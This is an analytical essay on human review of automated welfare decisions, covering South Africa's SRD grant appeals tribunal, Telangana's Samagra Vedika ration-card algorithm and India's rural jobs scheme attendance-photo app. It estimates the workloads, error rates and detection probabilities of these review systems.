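The workload would probably exceed the third row's estimate if the appeals process began to work, because more people would appeal. About 6.5 million people are on the system but are not being paid, and many of them may not bother to appeal at present. If all of them did, the workload would rise to the level in the second row.

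The other objection is the cost, which would be about R65 per review on these assumptions. If one appeal in ten is sound, the state spends R650 to find it, even if reviewers never miss one, and the appellant gets R370 for that month. On a narrow accounting view, this is worthwhile only if the correction lasts at least two months. SASSA decides the grant month by month, so an outdated tax record that a reviewer overrules in May can lead to another refusal in June. The reviewer would therefore need the authority to correct the record itself, or at least to make SASSA ignore it in future. That would also reduce the number of appeals, perhaps by a good deal, because the same error can give a person grounds to appeal every month.

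Brickhill replied to the whole argument on principle, saying that a government that can't afford to pay everyone who qualifies may openly tighten the eligibility rules but can't rely on faulty records to turn people away. Cost could still limit how carefully the state checks each case, but it is harder to see how it could justify keeping an appeal that can't correct the errors the state admits to.

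### The tribunal's members, money and backlog

Public figures on the tribunal's size are incomplete, but they all suggest it is very small. In *SASSA only has 10 staff members to deal with R350 grant application appeals* (2020), the opposition politician Bridget Masango cited a parliamentary reply according to which ten SASSA staff handled these appeals on top of their other duties. In 2025, two parliamentary committees recommended 22 candidates for the tribunal: twelve lawyers, nine doctors and one civil society member (Parliament of South Africa, 2025). It is unclear whether the minister appointed all of them or how many other members the tribunal has.

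The tribunal also hears appeals on ordinary grants, such as those for disability, where medical evidence matters, and its nine doctors suggest that it was built for this work. A parliamentary reply on the People's Assembly website reports 2,591 appeals on ordinary grants as of 30 September 2022. From April to July 2022 alone, the tribunal received 3,595,147 SRD appeals, according to a minister's reply in SowetanLIVE's *Sassa paid R34m to refugees and R63m to asylum seekers* (2022).

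The minister added that the tribunal had decided all of these appeals. Spending 15 minutes on each would have taken about 1,400 people working full time for four months. If the 22 candidates made up the whole tribunal and worked only on appeals, they would have less than 13 seconds for each one at a rate of a million a month. A tribunal ten times that size would have about two minutes for each.

The Department of Social Development spent R27.3 million on appeals adjudication in 2023/24 and R27.1 million in 2024/25, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Westerdale's *Sassa turns down over 98% of more than 10 million SRD grant appeals* reports that the department counted roughly 10 million SRD appeals. If those all fell in 2023/24, the department spent about R2.70 on each, enough for some 38 seconds of a reviewer's time at the cost assumed above. Unless another budget pays for most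 of the work, people can't be reading these appeals one by one. Most likely, software reruns most of the checks and the tribunal adopts the result.

The tribunal had no backlog in 2022, at least on paper, and a claimant should now get an answer within 90 days. We would expect this pattern when an office shortens its reviews to handle too many cases, but the tribunal's reviews may have been very short from the start.

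### What a 1% success rate implies

The department's numbers roughly support Brickhill's 99%. Westerdale reports about 112,000 successful appeals in the last financial year, or 1.1% of 10 million, although the same article puts the success rate at around 2%.

Like a low override rate, this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many appeals are sound. If one in ten is sound, 100,000 of a million monthly appeals should succeed. Only 10,000 do, so the tribunal would be rejecting at least nine in ten sound appeals. It could be upholding every sound appeal only if no more than one in 100 is sound.

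The department takes something close to that last view. Its director of appeals, John Mokoele, told Westerdale that better data validation had led to the "detection and exclusion" of many applicants and appellants, and that most appellants now realise an appeal may not help them. In effect, he treats the low success rate as a sign that the checks work. But appeals are checked against the same databases that led to the original refusals, and both sides in court accepted that those databases are unreliable, so a failed appeal is poor evidence that the refusal was correct.

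Whether a decision is sound also depends on how income is defined. Under SASSA's reading, the R700 deposit is income, and a tribunal that refuses the man a grant has applied the rule correctly. Under Twala's reading, the deposit isn't income and he should have the grant. A 1% success rate could therefore be nearly right under SASSA's definition and far too low under Twala's.

The department could estimate how many refused appeals were sound by drawing 400 at random, inviting the people who filed them to send documents, and having somebody outside the tribunal decide each case afresh. At an hour a case, this would take one person two and a half months. If about 10% turned out to be sound, the estimate would be accurate to within roughly three percentage points, provided that most people replied.

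### Too few staff, a closed rule, or a tight budget

The shortage of people would be enough on its own to prevent proper appeals, but it may not be what keeps the success rate at 1%. If the minister appointed 1,600 members and left regulation 6(c) in place, they would have 15 minutes to look at a file with almost nothing new in it. They might spot a few clerical errors, and they could confirm that a database had changed since the refusal. The man with the pharmacy receipt would still lose, because the error in his case, like most of the errors here, can't be detected from the file.

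The rule is therefore the better explanation of the result. The regulation contains it and the government conceded it, so it doesn't have to be inferred from statistics. Staffing may still explain why the rule exists. An office with ten people and hundreds of thousands of appeals has an obvious reason not to invite attachments, and the government introduced the rule in August 2021, less than a year after the reply about the ten staff. Van Eeden's remark that monthly relief needs a "speedy verification process" also fits. Staffing is a plausible guess, though the department doesn't appear to have given it as the reason.

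Twala found that the government used the checks to cut costs by reducing the number of recipients. He pointed out that the government had estimated that more than 18.3 million people were eligible but budgeted for only 10.5 million. The state answered that the safeguards prevent fraud and that the grant has never run out of money. This finding is also under appeal.

The spending figures fit a gradual tightening of the budget better than officials refusing appeals to stay under a limit. Fewer approvals lead to lower spending, and the Treasury then budgets less for the next year. Twala records as undisputed that the Treasury cut the SRD budget from R44 billion to R36 billion after approvals fell. If officials were refusing appeals to stay under a limit, refusals should ease when money is left over, as it often is. GroundUp's *R4.8-billion meant for social grants goes unspent* reports that the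 department underspent its grants budget in 2025/26, partly because of stricter verification and unpaid SRD beneficiaries. The gradual tightening can happen without anyone telling tribunal members to refuse appeals, because every successful appeal adds to spending and nobody in government gains from making appeals easier.

Changes to the eligibility rules have affected the number of approvals far more than appeals have. When the government lowered the income threshold and changed the other criteria in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million within a month. The 112,000 successful appeals in a whole year equal about 2% of that drop.

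In 2023/24 the department left R5.5 million of its small R32.7 million appeals budget unspent, which is hard to explain if a shortage of reviewers was the only problem. GCIS's *Social Development*, a chapter from the government's communication service, reports a later allocation of R114.3 million over three years, or about R38 million a year, with the stated purpose of strengthening systems, including records management. Even if all of it went on salaries, it would pay for fewer than 80 reviewers at the cost assumed here.

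The Supreme Court of Appeal's ruling may show which of these explanations is right. If the court upholds the deletion of "not" from regulation 6(c), appellants will be able to submit receipts and dismissal letters, but the tribunal may be no larger than before. A sharp rise in the success rate would mean that the rule had been the main obstacle. If the rate stayed near 1%, the most likely reason would be that the tribunal did not have time to read the new documents.

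## Telangana, India: officials who could overrule the welfare algorithm

Officials in Telangana, a southern Indian state of more than 30 million people, had wider powers than South Africa's tribunal, which has to decide without new evidence. They could visit a family at home and overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but they often accepted its decisions.

A food security card, usually called a ration card, lets poor families in Telangana buy rice at ₹1 a kilogram instead of about ₹40. To qualify, a family must have an annual income below ₹150,000 in the countryside or ₹200,000 in a town. It can't own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, and no member may have a regular job. The state checks these conditions with Samagra Vedika, a system the Hyderabad police first used in 2016 to profile people of interest. According to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food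 to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation in partnership with Al Jazeera, the state piloted the system in the food scheme, also in 2016, and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018.

### How the software gave a rickshaw puller a car

Samagra Vedika draws on up to 30 government databases, including those for vehicles, property, electricity connections and pensions. It links them mainly by name and address, and also appears to use birth dates, phone numbers and fathers' names. Clerks spell the same name in different ways, so the software can't require an exact match. It uses *entity resolution*, a technique for deciding whether two records describe the same person.

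Amnesty International describes three usual steps in matching records. The software first cleans the records and groups similar ones, so that it doesn't have to compare every record with every other. It then scores how similar each pair within a group is, and treats pairs above a cut-off as the same person. Finally, it joins the matched records into a profile. If the profile contains a car, Samagra Vedika tags the family as ineligible. The state has not published the cut-off or the exact design.

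With a high cut-off, the software misses some real car owners. Lowering it links more people to cars that belong to someone else. Even a low rate of wrong matches can make a large share of the flags wrong. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 households own a car, and the software finds all 30 but also links 1% of the other 970 to someone else's car. It flags about 40 households, and about a quarter of those flags are wrong. If the rate of wrong matches rises to 5%, more than 60% are wrong.

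The state has said the software links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. This could mean that less than 5% of flags are wrong, but if "cases" means households checked, most of the flags could be wrong.

Bismillah Bee, a widow who peels garlic for a living, shares a three-room house in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives. Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. In 2021, when he was dying of cancer, the Samagra Vedika algorithm mistook him for Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. Allowing for missing middle names helps the software match a person's records across registers, but it can also combine different people's records.

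The state had cancelled the family's card in 2016. Officials left Bee's renewal application undecided for four years, then refused it in 2021 because of the car. A local charity, ASEEM, helped her find the car's registration number and trace its real owner. The officials accepted that the algorithm had made an error, but then told her the family's income was too high, which the investigation found to be untrue. She said nobody had come to look at her house. In January 2024 she was still waiting for a card.

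### The duty to justify disagreement

The rules still required officials to check applicants in person, but officials also had to consult Samagra Vedika before deciding. They could follow its result or give reasons and evidence against it. To reject a finding that a family owned a car, an official had to show that the family did not own one, which probably meant visiting the home or searching the vehicle register. Accepting the finding required no comparable work, so the rule made the extra work of disagreeing, described earlier, a formal requirement.

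There is a decent case for requiring officials to justify approvals, because an official who can approve anyone without giving a reason can also sell approvals. But the rule could also have covered refusals. An official who refused a family for owning a car could have been required to record the car's registration number and confirm who owned it, as Bee eventually did.

Shrivastava (2024), in *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)*, reports that officials often favoured the algorithm's decision even when claimants brought proof. The reporters worked in three states for two years, filed more than 50 requests for public records and interviewed dozens of officials and claimants. Their findings are good evidence that officials deferred to the algorithm, but no override rate is public, so nobody outside the government can say how often officials overruled it. A petition to the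 Supreme Court listed about ten wrongful exclusions in Telangana, and the reporters visited three of the families and confirmed the errors.

Simple automation bias doesn't explain Bee's case well. The officials dropped the car match when she disproved it, then found another ground for refusal. Shrivastava says the system also inflated the incomes of poor widows, so the second ground may have come from the same profile. Or the officials may have been under pressure to refuse. SQ Masood, the ASEEM activist who brought the court case, says the government aims to remove as many people as possible from the lists.

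Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, defended the system by criticising the in-person verification that came before it, which he told the investigation was "based on the discretion of officials, opaque and misused and led to corruption". An audit of another Telangana scheme, which pays pensions to elderly, widowed and disabled people, provides some support for this. For *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme*, which covers 2018 to 2021, the national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined 960 cases and found that officials had approved 312 without a verification report and 202 without an application. It also found 38 cases in which local officials had used their own fingerprints to draw the pensions of people who had died.

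So the old checks were often poor and sometimes hid theft. But the missing reports might equally reflect overworked or untrained staff, and CAG's *Evaluation of Controls in Aasara IT Application* criticises the training. The pension software also didn't record the name of the official who verified a case, which would make both laziness and theft hard to trace.

Ranjan also told South First (*Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, 2024) that the algorithm filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, up from 84%. Neither figure measures how many eligible people the algorithm also filtered out.

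### Cancellation without review

Officials had to justify disagreeing with the algorithm when they handled applications. But many families who already had a card lost it without any review, and found out when the dealer at the ration shop turned them away.

The law required a notice to each family, but an official in the civil supplies department, which runs the scheme, admitted in The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown* (2020) that with so many cancellations it was "not practical to follow this process". The official said families with a genuine case could come to the office afterwards and get a new card.

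Masood's challenge reached the Supreme Court on 27 April 2022. The Hindu's *Supreme Court slams Telangana for ‘en masse’ cancellation* reports that the state's lawyer said a "system check" had identified the bogus cards. Justice B.R. Gavai objected that this involved no human intervention. When the lawyer suggested that the families could apply again, Gavai compared it to convicting a person and then holding the trial.

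The Supreme Court of India, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), directed the state to verify in the field all the cards it had cancelled under a 2016 directive from the central government. It also told the state's chief secretary to explain on affidavit what field checks, if any, had preceded the cancellations. The order calls for speed but doesn't specify the number of officers or set a standard for the visits.

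### What the 7.5% measures

The cancellations at issue numbered about 1.9 million. The state received 491,899 applications for verification and had processed 205,734 of them by July 2022, the latest figure available to the Pulitzer Center investigation. It approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%. The investigation concludes that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongfully rejected, and that the software's error rate is therefore much higher than the state's figure of 5%. But the 7.5% is a share of processed applications, not an error rate for Samagra Vedika, and it has a different denominator from the state's 5%.

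The Samagra Vedika software can't have caused most of the cancellations. The investigation dates all 1.9 million from 2016 onwards, but a state affidavit described by The Caravan counts 1,861,171 since 2014, including about 1,171,000 in 2014 itself, two years before the software existed. Officials also cancelled cards that nobody had used for six months. Two families who lost their cards this way told The Caravan that they had tried to collect their rations but the shop's fingerprint reader had rejected them. These may well be exclusion errors, but changing the matching software's cut-off wouldn't prevent them, because a faulty fingerprint reader caused them.

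The 7.5% figure could overstate the share of cancellations that were wrong. People chose whether to apply, and a family that really owned a car had little reason to do so. Families' circumstances also changed. A man with a steady job in 2016 may have lost it by 2022, making his family eligible for a card even though the original cancellation was right.

Other factors could make this share too low. Many entitled families may not have heard of the exercise, or may have moved away or given up. Some that were entitled in 2016 had perhaps bought a car since. The reviewers could also have rejected sound claims. Bee was refused even after she produced the real owner of the car attributed to her husband. If the reviewers recognised only half of the sound claims, the true share among the processed applications would be 15%.

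Because of these uncertainties, estimates of how many families were wrongly excluded vary widely. If the 15,471 approved families were the only ones, they would make up 0.8% of the 1.9 million cancellations. If 7.5% of all cancellations were wrong, about 143,000 families lost their food subsidy by mistake. The true number could be higher still if reviewers refused many valid claims.

Little is known about the rest of the exercise. Masood told South First that, according to the chief secretary, a million people had applied again. He took this as proof that the technology had failed, but a new application doesn't show that the applicant is eligible. Parasa (2024), in a fact-check of rumours about cancelled cards, cites a December 2023 press report that verification had restored about 983 cards. That is fewer than the state had already approved in July 2022, so the figure probably covers a single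 district.

### Half a million home visits in fifteen days

The state planned to do the field checks on 491,899 applications between 4 and 20 July 2022. Excluding Sundays, that left 15 days, or about 32,800 applications a day. NGOs warned that field officers would rush.

The state doesn't appear to have published how many officers did the work. If each of Telangana's roughly 600 mandals (sub-districts) had supplied two officers, each officer would have had to visit 27 homes a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves under 18 minutes per home, including travel and the report. Visiting all 1.9 million households, as the court's wording seems to require, would have taken about four times as many officers.

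The state didn't keep to the timetable and had processed 42% of the applications by the latest July figure. If that work began on 4 July and took the whole month, the same 1,200 officers would each have needed to make only seven visits a day, a reasonable pace. The delay is therefore slight evidence against the theory that officers simply signed everything off to meet the deadline. However, "processed" may not always mean that anyone visited the home, and finding out would have required a back-check of a few hundred refusals. Hyderabad News Hunt's *76,842 ration cards to be cancelled after ground-level verification* describes a six-month field inquiry into a different list, of cards that had gone unused.

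The ordinary handling of applications provides better evidence of a staff shortage. In June 2021 the state decided to clear 497,000 pending applications in about a week, or some 71,000 a day. According to Telangana Today's *Telangana govt to begin processing of pending ration card applications* (2021), a revenue inspector would verify each applicant's eligibility, a more senior officer would check the application, and a recommendation would go to the district supply officer. Officials had to complete both levels of review within that same week.

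By 5 July the department had issued only about 12,000 cards. The Hans India's *Staff crunch hits work at Telangana civil supplies department* quotes staff in Hyderabad saying there were "no officers to reject or approve applications". Posts for rationing officers and supply inspectors had been vacant for years, and there were too few inspectors for field enquiries.

Officials refused Bee's application in 2021. That year they also refused Maher Bee, another Hyderabad applicant, who had been waiting since 2018. Their reason was that she owned a four-wheeler, although polio had paralysed her husband's left leg and he couldn't drive. The investigation gives the year of these refusals but not the month, so linking them to the clearance drive is only a guess. If they did result from the drive, a shortage of time would help to explain why nobody visited either woman.

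The staff shortage continued in 2025, when the state took applications for new ration cards. In May, about 400,000 applications in Hyderabad were still unchecked. The Hans India's *Verification of New Ration Card Applications to Begin in June* reports that the department had asked others to lend it staff. Farooqui's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* reports that officials planned to visit homes to look for vehicles and electricity bills, and to telephone applicants who were out. Calls are quicker than visits, but officials can't see over the phone whether an applicant has a vehicle.

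According to official figures in Murthy's *Telangana* (2025), the state received 2,827,264 applications in the first half of 2025, approved 369,095 and rejected 16,391. It approved 96% of the applications it decided, but 86% of all applications were still undecided. Many people applied more than once, which inflates the backlog. Even so, the shortage mostly produced delays this time rather than unexamined refusals. Some refused applicants still complained that they had received neither a visit nor a reason (The Hans India, *BPL families left high & dry after rejection of ration card applications*).

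South First reported in January 2024 that the state was using Samagra Vedika for new applications, but it is unclear whether the state used the system for the cards it issued in 2025.

### Amnesty's attempted audit

The state's IT department refused a request for Samagra Vedika's source code, which made it harder for outsiders to measure the system's errors. The department said that Posidex Technologies, the private company that built the system, had "rights over" the code. India's information law protects trade secrets but allows disclosure when the larger public interest justifies it. Amnesty International notes that the department didn't consider whether it did in this case.

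Amnesty spent 2023 trying to get around the refusal. Posidex also sells EntityMatch, the general matching program that Samagra Vedika is based on, and customers can send it records over the internet and receive the matches. Amnesty planned to submit invented records in the format of the state's databases. Because the researchers would have written the records, they would have known which pairs described the same person. By varying the number of true matches and other features of the data, they could have measured how often the program was wrong and whether it was wrong more often for some groups. The records would have worked much like seeded errors, but to test the software instead of the reviewers.

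The researchers never ran the test, because access to EntityMatch cost too much. Buyers may also have to sign a confidentiality agreement, which could have stopped Amnesty from publishing the results.

A successful test could have shown whether EntityMatch tends to confuse people called Syed Ali with people called Syed Hyder Ali, and how the error rate changes with the cut-off. But the results might not have fully applied to Telangana, which may use a different cut-off from the standard product and whose real records contain mistakes that nobody would think to invent. Amnesty would also have learned nothing about the officials from the test.

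### Staffing, deference or secrecy

Each of the three explanations accounts for a different part of what happened. Staff shortages explain the delays best. They may also explain why officials didn't visit applicants, especially during the one-week drive of 2021. The department's staff complained of the shortages, and vacancies that last for years are hard to dismiss as an excuse.

A staff shortage is a weaker explanation for the cancellations. At ten homes a day and 220 working days a year, about 240 officers, or fewer than one for every two mandals, could have visited in one year all 521,000 households that lost their cards in 2016. Sending notices would have taken even less work. The department may not have had 240 officers to spare, but the state could have cancelled the cards more slowly and chose not to.

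A staff shortage doesn't explain the end of Bee's case either. Officials found time to review her evidence, and they agreed with it. More staff might have shortened her four-year wait, but she then needed an official willing to approve her, or a superior who would ask where the income figure came from. The rule required officials to justify their decision only when they overruled the software.

Secrecy mainly obstructed second-line audit by outsiders. Bee disproved the match without seeing any code, and an official with access to the vehicle register could have done the same. Estimating how many cancellations were wrong is also possible without the code, by visiting the homes of a random sample of people whose cards were cancelled, but journalists can rarely afford this. In *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025), one of the investigation's reporters recalls that in Haryana,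 another Indian state, the team had hundreds of thousands of names and no resources to knock on every door.

The CAG had the data access and staff to measure wrongful cancellations. For its pension audit, it obtained the scheme's database and surveyed 480 recipients, 32 of whom were ineligible by their own account. Visiting 480 randomly chosen families with cancelled cards would have estimated the share of wrongful cancellations to within about two and a half percentage points, if that share were near 7.5%. The section on Telangana's subsidised rice in the CAG's later *Report of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India* (2025) concerned rice that ineligible people had collected. Hyderabad Mail reports that the CAG found 83,545 ineligible or dead recipients.

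Andhrajyothy (2026), a Telugu newspaper, reports that the central government is preparing to remove ineligible cardholders across India, after a study by its food department found that some cardholders own cars or work for the government. If states identify car owners by matching names, they will have to decide whether an official visits the family before or after the card stops working.

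## India's rural jobs scheme: orders to check every attendance photograph with existing staff

Officials in India's rural jobs scheme have to decide whether photographs of labourers are genuine, much as officials in Telangana had to decide whether software had linked a family to the right car. In July 2025 the central government ordered them to check every photograph, using the staff they already had.

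The Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme (MGNREGS) promised 100 days of paid manual work a year to any rural household that asked for it. LibTech India, a research and advocacy group, reports in *Declining Employment and Earnings Under MGNREGA in FY 2025–26* (2026) that 49 million households worked under the scheme in its last full year, not counting some smaller states. They worked an average of 43 days at about ₹267 a day. A successor scheme replaced MGNREGS on 1 July 2026 but kept the attendance app.

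### Two photographs a day

The app is the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS). A worksite supervisor, called a mate, photographs the workers at the start and end of the day. The phone stamps each picture with the time and place. The mate can take the pictures offline but needs an internet connection to upload them.

The ministry introduced the app in 2021 and made it compulsory in 2022 to stop proxy attendance, in which the muster roll (the worksite's attendance list) includes people who never came and somebody collects their wages. In *NMMS App*, an article in a government technology magazine, Pandey presents the photographs as a guarantee that the attendance records match what happened at the worksite.

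A photograph proves attendance only if somebody looks at it. Chakradhar Buddha, a LibTech India researcher who also worked on the group's employment report, wrote in The Wire that the app would accept a picture of a tree or a blank wall. He asked the ministry for records of the app's pilot, and it replied "No information available". The ministry later told other people that it had held the pilot in Rajasthan.

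Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* describes seven kinds of misuse that the ministry listed in a letter of 8 July 2025. The right-hand column below is an estimate of what a checker would need in order to notice each one.

| Misuse | What a checker has to examine |
| --- | --- |
| The photograph has nothing to do with the work | The photograph |
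| The photograph is an old one, not taken live | The photograph, closely |
| The number of workers shown differs from the number recorded | The photograph and the muster roll |
| The recorded numbers of men and women are inconsistent | The photograph and the muster roll |
| The same photograph appears on several muster rolls | The photograph and all the others from the area |
| The morning and afternoon photographs don't match | Both photographs |
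| The afternoon photograph is missing | The upload record |

A clerk can spot a photograph of a tree or a blank wall at a glance, but finding reused photographs means comparing them with each other. Ten thousand photographs make about 50 million pairs, too many for any clerk to check. Software can easily find exact copies and detect when an afternoon photograph is missing. A human is more useful for judging whether the people in a photograph are really working.

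Some mates had also found a way around the app's controls. The app would not record a new day's attendance if the previous afternoon's photograph was missing, so they uninstalled and reinstalled it.

### The order of July 2025

The ministry told states to set up monitoring cells at state, district and block level (a block is a group of villages within a district). Village councils had to verify 100% of the photographs uploaded each day. Blocks had to cross-check 20%, districts 10% and states 5%. Offices had to keep the verified photographs for a year or until a social audit (a public audit in the village). Down To Earth reported that the cells were to use "existing human resources", and Buddha says the ministry provided no extra staff, training or equipment.

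The same order tied wages more tightly to the photographs. A worker with two photographs could receive the full day's wage, with one photograph half of it, and with none nothing. If a woman digs her whole quota of earth but the afternoon upload fails because the site has no signal, she loses about ₹133 at the average wage.

The four levels of checking won't help her because she has no photograph to check. Checkers look for people who were paid without working, but workers wrongly excluded by this scheme often have no photograph on record. Buddha says mates had to submit screenshots or ticket numbers when the app failed, but he found no working way for workers to challenge being wrongly marked absent. He also reports that officials in the Nallamala forest had stopped offering work to Chenchu communities because they feared being held responsible for wages the app had failed to record. This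 account comes from one researcher's opinion article, but the officials' response is plausible given the rule's penalties.

### How often a false photograph would be caught

The village check is the front-line review, and the three upper levels back-check it by sampling. The value of their samples depends mainly on how many false photographs they catch that the village let through.

If the block, district and state choose their samples independently and their staff recognise every false photograph they check, the chance that all three levels miss a given one is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 68.4%, so the chance that at least one catches it is 31.6%. If staff recognise only one in ten of the false photographs they check, the block's chance of catching it is 2%, the district's 1% and the state's 0.5%. The chance that at least one of them catches it is then 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995), or about 3.5%.

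The share of false photographs caught also depends on how the levels draw their samples. If the district rechecks only photographs from the block's sample, and the state only photographs from the district's, nobody above the village checks 80% of photographs. Careful checks then catch 20% of the false ones instead of 32%. If the levels avoid each other's samples, they catch 35% with the same amount of work. Rechecking the same photograph helps test whether the block did its job, but a state that mainly wants to find fraud should avoid it.

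In any case, if staff checked carefully and the samples were independent, the block and district alone would catch 28%, so the state's sample would add less than four percentage points.

The 3.5% chance of detection applies to a single photograph. A mate who uploads two false photographs a day for 24 working days submits 48 in total, and the chance that at least one is caught is about 82%. If reviewers look carefully, that chance reaches 90% after three days. These figures are too high because they assume that each check is independent, and a reviewer who accepts a mate's picture on Monday will probably accept a similar one on Tuesday. Even so, poor checking can deter a persistent cheat if being caught once has serious consequences, but not if the only consequence is losing that day's false wage.

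The village check could raise all of these figures. If village councils honestly caught 90% of false photographs, the upper levels would have few left to find. But a council often runs the works whose attendance it verifies, and its own officials may have put the false names on the roll. Reviewing 100% of photographs at this level is therefore weaker protection than it sounds.

### How much work the order created

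LibTech India counts 2.1 billion person-days of work in 2025–26, and its quarterly figures imply that about 970 million of them fell between April and June. Assuming an average of ten workers per photograph, the mates uploaded about 2.1 million photographs a day in those three months. The next table divides the checks among roughly 250,000 village councils, 7,000 blocks, 750 districts and the 19 states with work in LibTech India's data.

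| Level | Share checked | Photographs per office per day | Time at 1 minute each | Time at 5 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Village council | 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Block | 20% | 61 | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| District | 10% | 284 | 4.7 hours | 24 hours |
| State | 5% | 5,600 | 94 hours | 470 hours |

Each higher level checks a smaller percentage of the photographs, but each office has many more to check because there are far fewer offices. A state would need about 12 people working eight-hour days to glance at its 5%, and nearly 60 to compare each photograph with the muster roll and the matching morning or afternoon photograph. Across the country, five-minute checks would take the equivalent of about 30,000 full-time staff in the busy season, with most of the work in the villages.

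On these assumptions, the average village has few photographs to check. Buddha writes that officials at every level would have to verify hundreds a day, which fits the districts but not the typical village. He also says that thousands arrive daily in the summer in Adivasi (indigenous) areas, where much of the work takes place, so some offices are badly overloaded despite the low average. A council with one clerk and a poor connection might struggle with even ten photographs, because opening and storing the files also takes time.

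So a staff shortage plausibly explains weak checking by districts and states. It is a less convincing explanation for the ordinary village council, which could probably spare 43 minutes a day for checking but may not want to find anything wrong.

The ministry doesn't appear to have published how many people work in the cells or how many of their posts are vacant. There also seem to be no public figures on how many photographs the cells examined and rejected. A report that every district had reached its 10% wouldn't show how carefully officials checked the photographs, because an official can tick off 284 of them in a few minutes. The ministry could test this at little cost by placing 200 known false photographs in the districts' samples. If officials detect one false photograph in ten, they would reject about 20 of these. The ministry would have to tell the payment office about the false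 photographs in advance, so that no wages depended on the test.

### The successor scheme and its AI

Parliament replaced MGNREGS with the Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act (VB-G RAM G), which raises the guarantee from 100 to 125 days a year and requires most states to pay 40% of the cost. The higher guarantee may not add many attendance photographs, since only 4.5% of working households reached 100 days in 2025–26. The act also stops the works for 60 days a year during sowing and harvest, so the same work would have to fit into about ten months.

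The preamble to the Parliament of India's *Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (2025) mentions biometric authentication, mobile monitoring of worksites and the use of AI for "planning, audits and fraud-risk mitigation". PRS Legislative Research's *Bill Summary* also lists dashboards for tracking works in real time and weekly public disclosure. Village councils keep their double role under the act, executing the works assigned to them and maintaining the records while also serving, together with the bodies above them, as the main authorities for monitoring the scheme.

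In July 2026, three weeks after the scheme began, Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026) reported that AI would identify possible irregularities and support decisions, but would not approve or reject projects automatically. Humans would make the final decision. The software would do the searching, which people do badly at this scale, but staff would still need time to review what it flags.

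### More than 200,000 suspected duplicates in one district

The new scheme had been running for seven weeks when the ministry held a video conference with Rajasthan's government about suspected fraud, involving about 256,000 cases of duplicated photographs in the state's records of workers' face authentication. Some 205,000 of them came from one district, Jaisalmer, according to an ANI news agency report carried by webindia123, *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026).

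The state sent a senior official, Hemant Swaroop Mathur, with five teams to villages in Sam, the block at the centre of the case. In most areas they found no workers and no sign of work. Mathur said that payments had been made at some locations where no work was done, and that somebody had probably cloned the official app to get around it. People also reportedly marked attendance from outside the 50-metre zone around the worksite.

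The investigation was still under way, and duplicate photographs don't prove theft, since a mate with a bad connection could upload the same picture twice. But a bad connection can't explain a missing pond or road. The number of false entries also fits the officials' estimate that the irregularities were worth tens of millions of rupees. At ₹267 a day, 205,000 false entries would be worth about ₹55 million if each represented a whole day, or half that if each represented one of the day's two photographs.

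It isn't clear whether the 2025 percentages still applied under the new scheme. If they did, and upper-level officials had checked their samples with only a one-in-ten chance of noticing each duplicate, those officials should have found about 7,000 of the 205,000. If they had checked carefully, they would have found about 65,000. Some of the checks may have worked, since Mathur said that "a significant number of cases have been rejected", though he didn't say when or by whom. He also credited a government audit of the app with finding its flaws. Still, officials who had noticed thousands of false entries in one block would have had good reason to visit it before the ministry called.

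A cloned app also limits what a careful reviewer can detect. If the clone can attach false coordinates to an old photograph of real labourers, a reviewer could spend half an hour on the file without finding a contradiction. Finding the fraud would then require comparing the photograph with others or visiting the site.

### Who follows up the flags

If officials had spent five minutes on each of the 205,000 duplicates, the work would have taken about 17,000 hours, or nine years for one person. The five teams avoided this by visiting the locations instead. Six locations accounted for about 181,000 of the duplicates, or 88%, and one of them, Pochhina, had nearly 60,000. A visit that finds no work at Pochhina does more to settle those cases than reviewing the photographs.

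Grouping works well when the fraud is concentrated. The other 51,000 duplicates in Rajasthan were spread across the rest of the state, and there is no public account of who examined them. Five teams led from the state capital could hardly visit every village with a few dozen flags. Block staff would have to make those visits, on top of checking their 20% sample if that duty continued.

The ministry responded with a better app. Odisha Diary's *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version* (2026) reports that on 23 October 2026 the rural development minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, launched a version developed with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, an engineering university. According to Dainik Jagran, a Hindi newspaper, it has AI face verification, a liveness check to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera, and measures against cloning. The new version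 can also record attendance offline, which should help workers at sites without a signal. Four days after the launch, Naidunia, another Hindi newspaper, reported that Chhattisgarh state would introduce it soon.

Chouhan said that recording attendance doesn't automatically trigger payment. Software flags suspicious or reused photographs, and the authorities withhold wage lists and fund transfers until somebody has verified the entries. This is a much stronger control than checking a sample after payment, because a false wage isn't paid while the entry is still flagged.

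It also puts workers at the mercy of slow reviewers. The act requires wages to be paid weekly, or at the latest within a fortnight of the work. Suppose the software checks each face twice a day and wrongly flags one image in a hundred. A crew of ten produces 120 images in a six-day week, so there is about a 70% chance of at least one false flag. If one open flag holds up the whole wage list, all ten workers wait because of it. (In practice the false flags might fall on the same few people each week, such as those with an outdated reference photograph, which would make fewer crews wait but leave some of them waiting constantly.)

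Two images for each of 2.1 billion person-days would make 4.2 billion images a year nationwide. A 1% false-flag rate would produce 42 million false flags, or about 16 a day for each block. At five minutes each, these would take about 80 minutes of desk work. One official per block could manage this on an average day, though the load would nearly double from April to June. But an official at a desk may not be able to tell whether a woman whose photograph matched poorly was at the site. If even two of the 16 flags need a visit, the visits could take most of a day in a large block.

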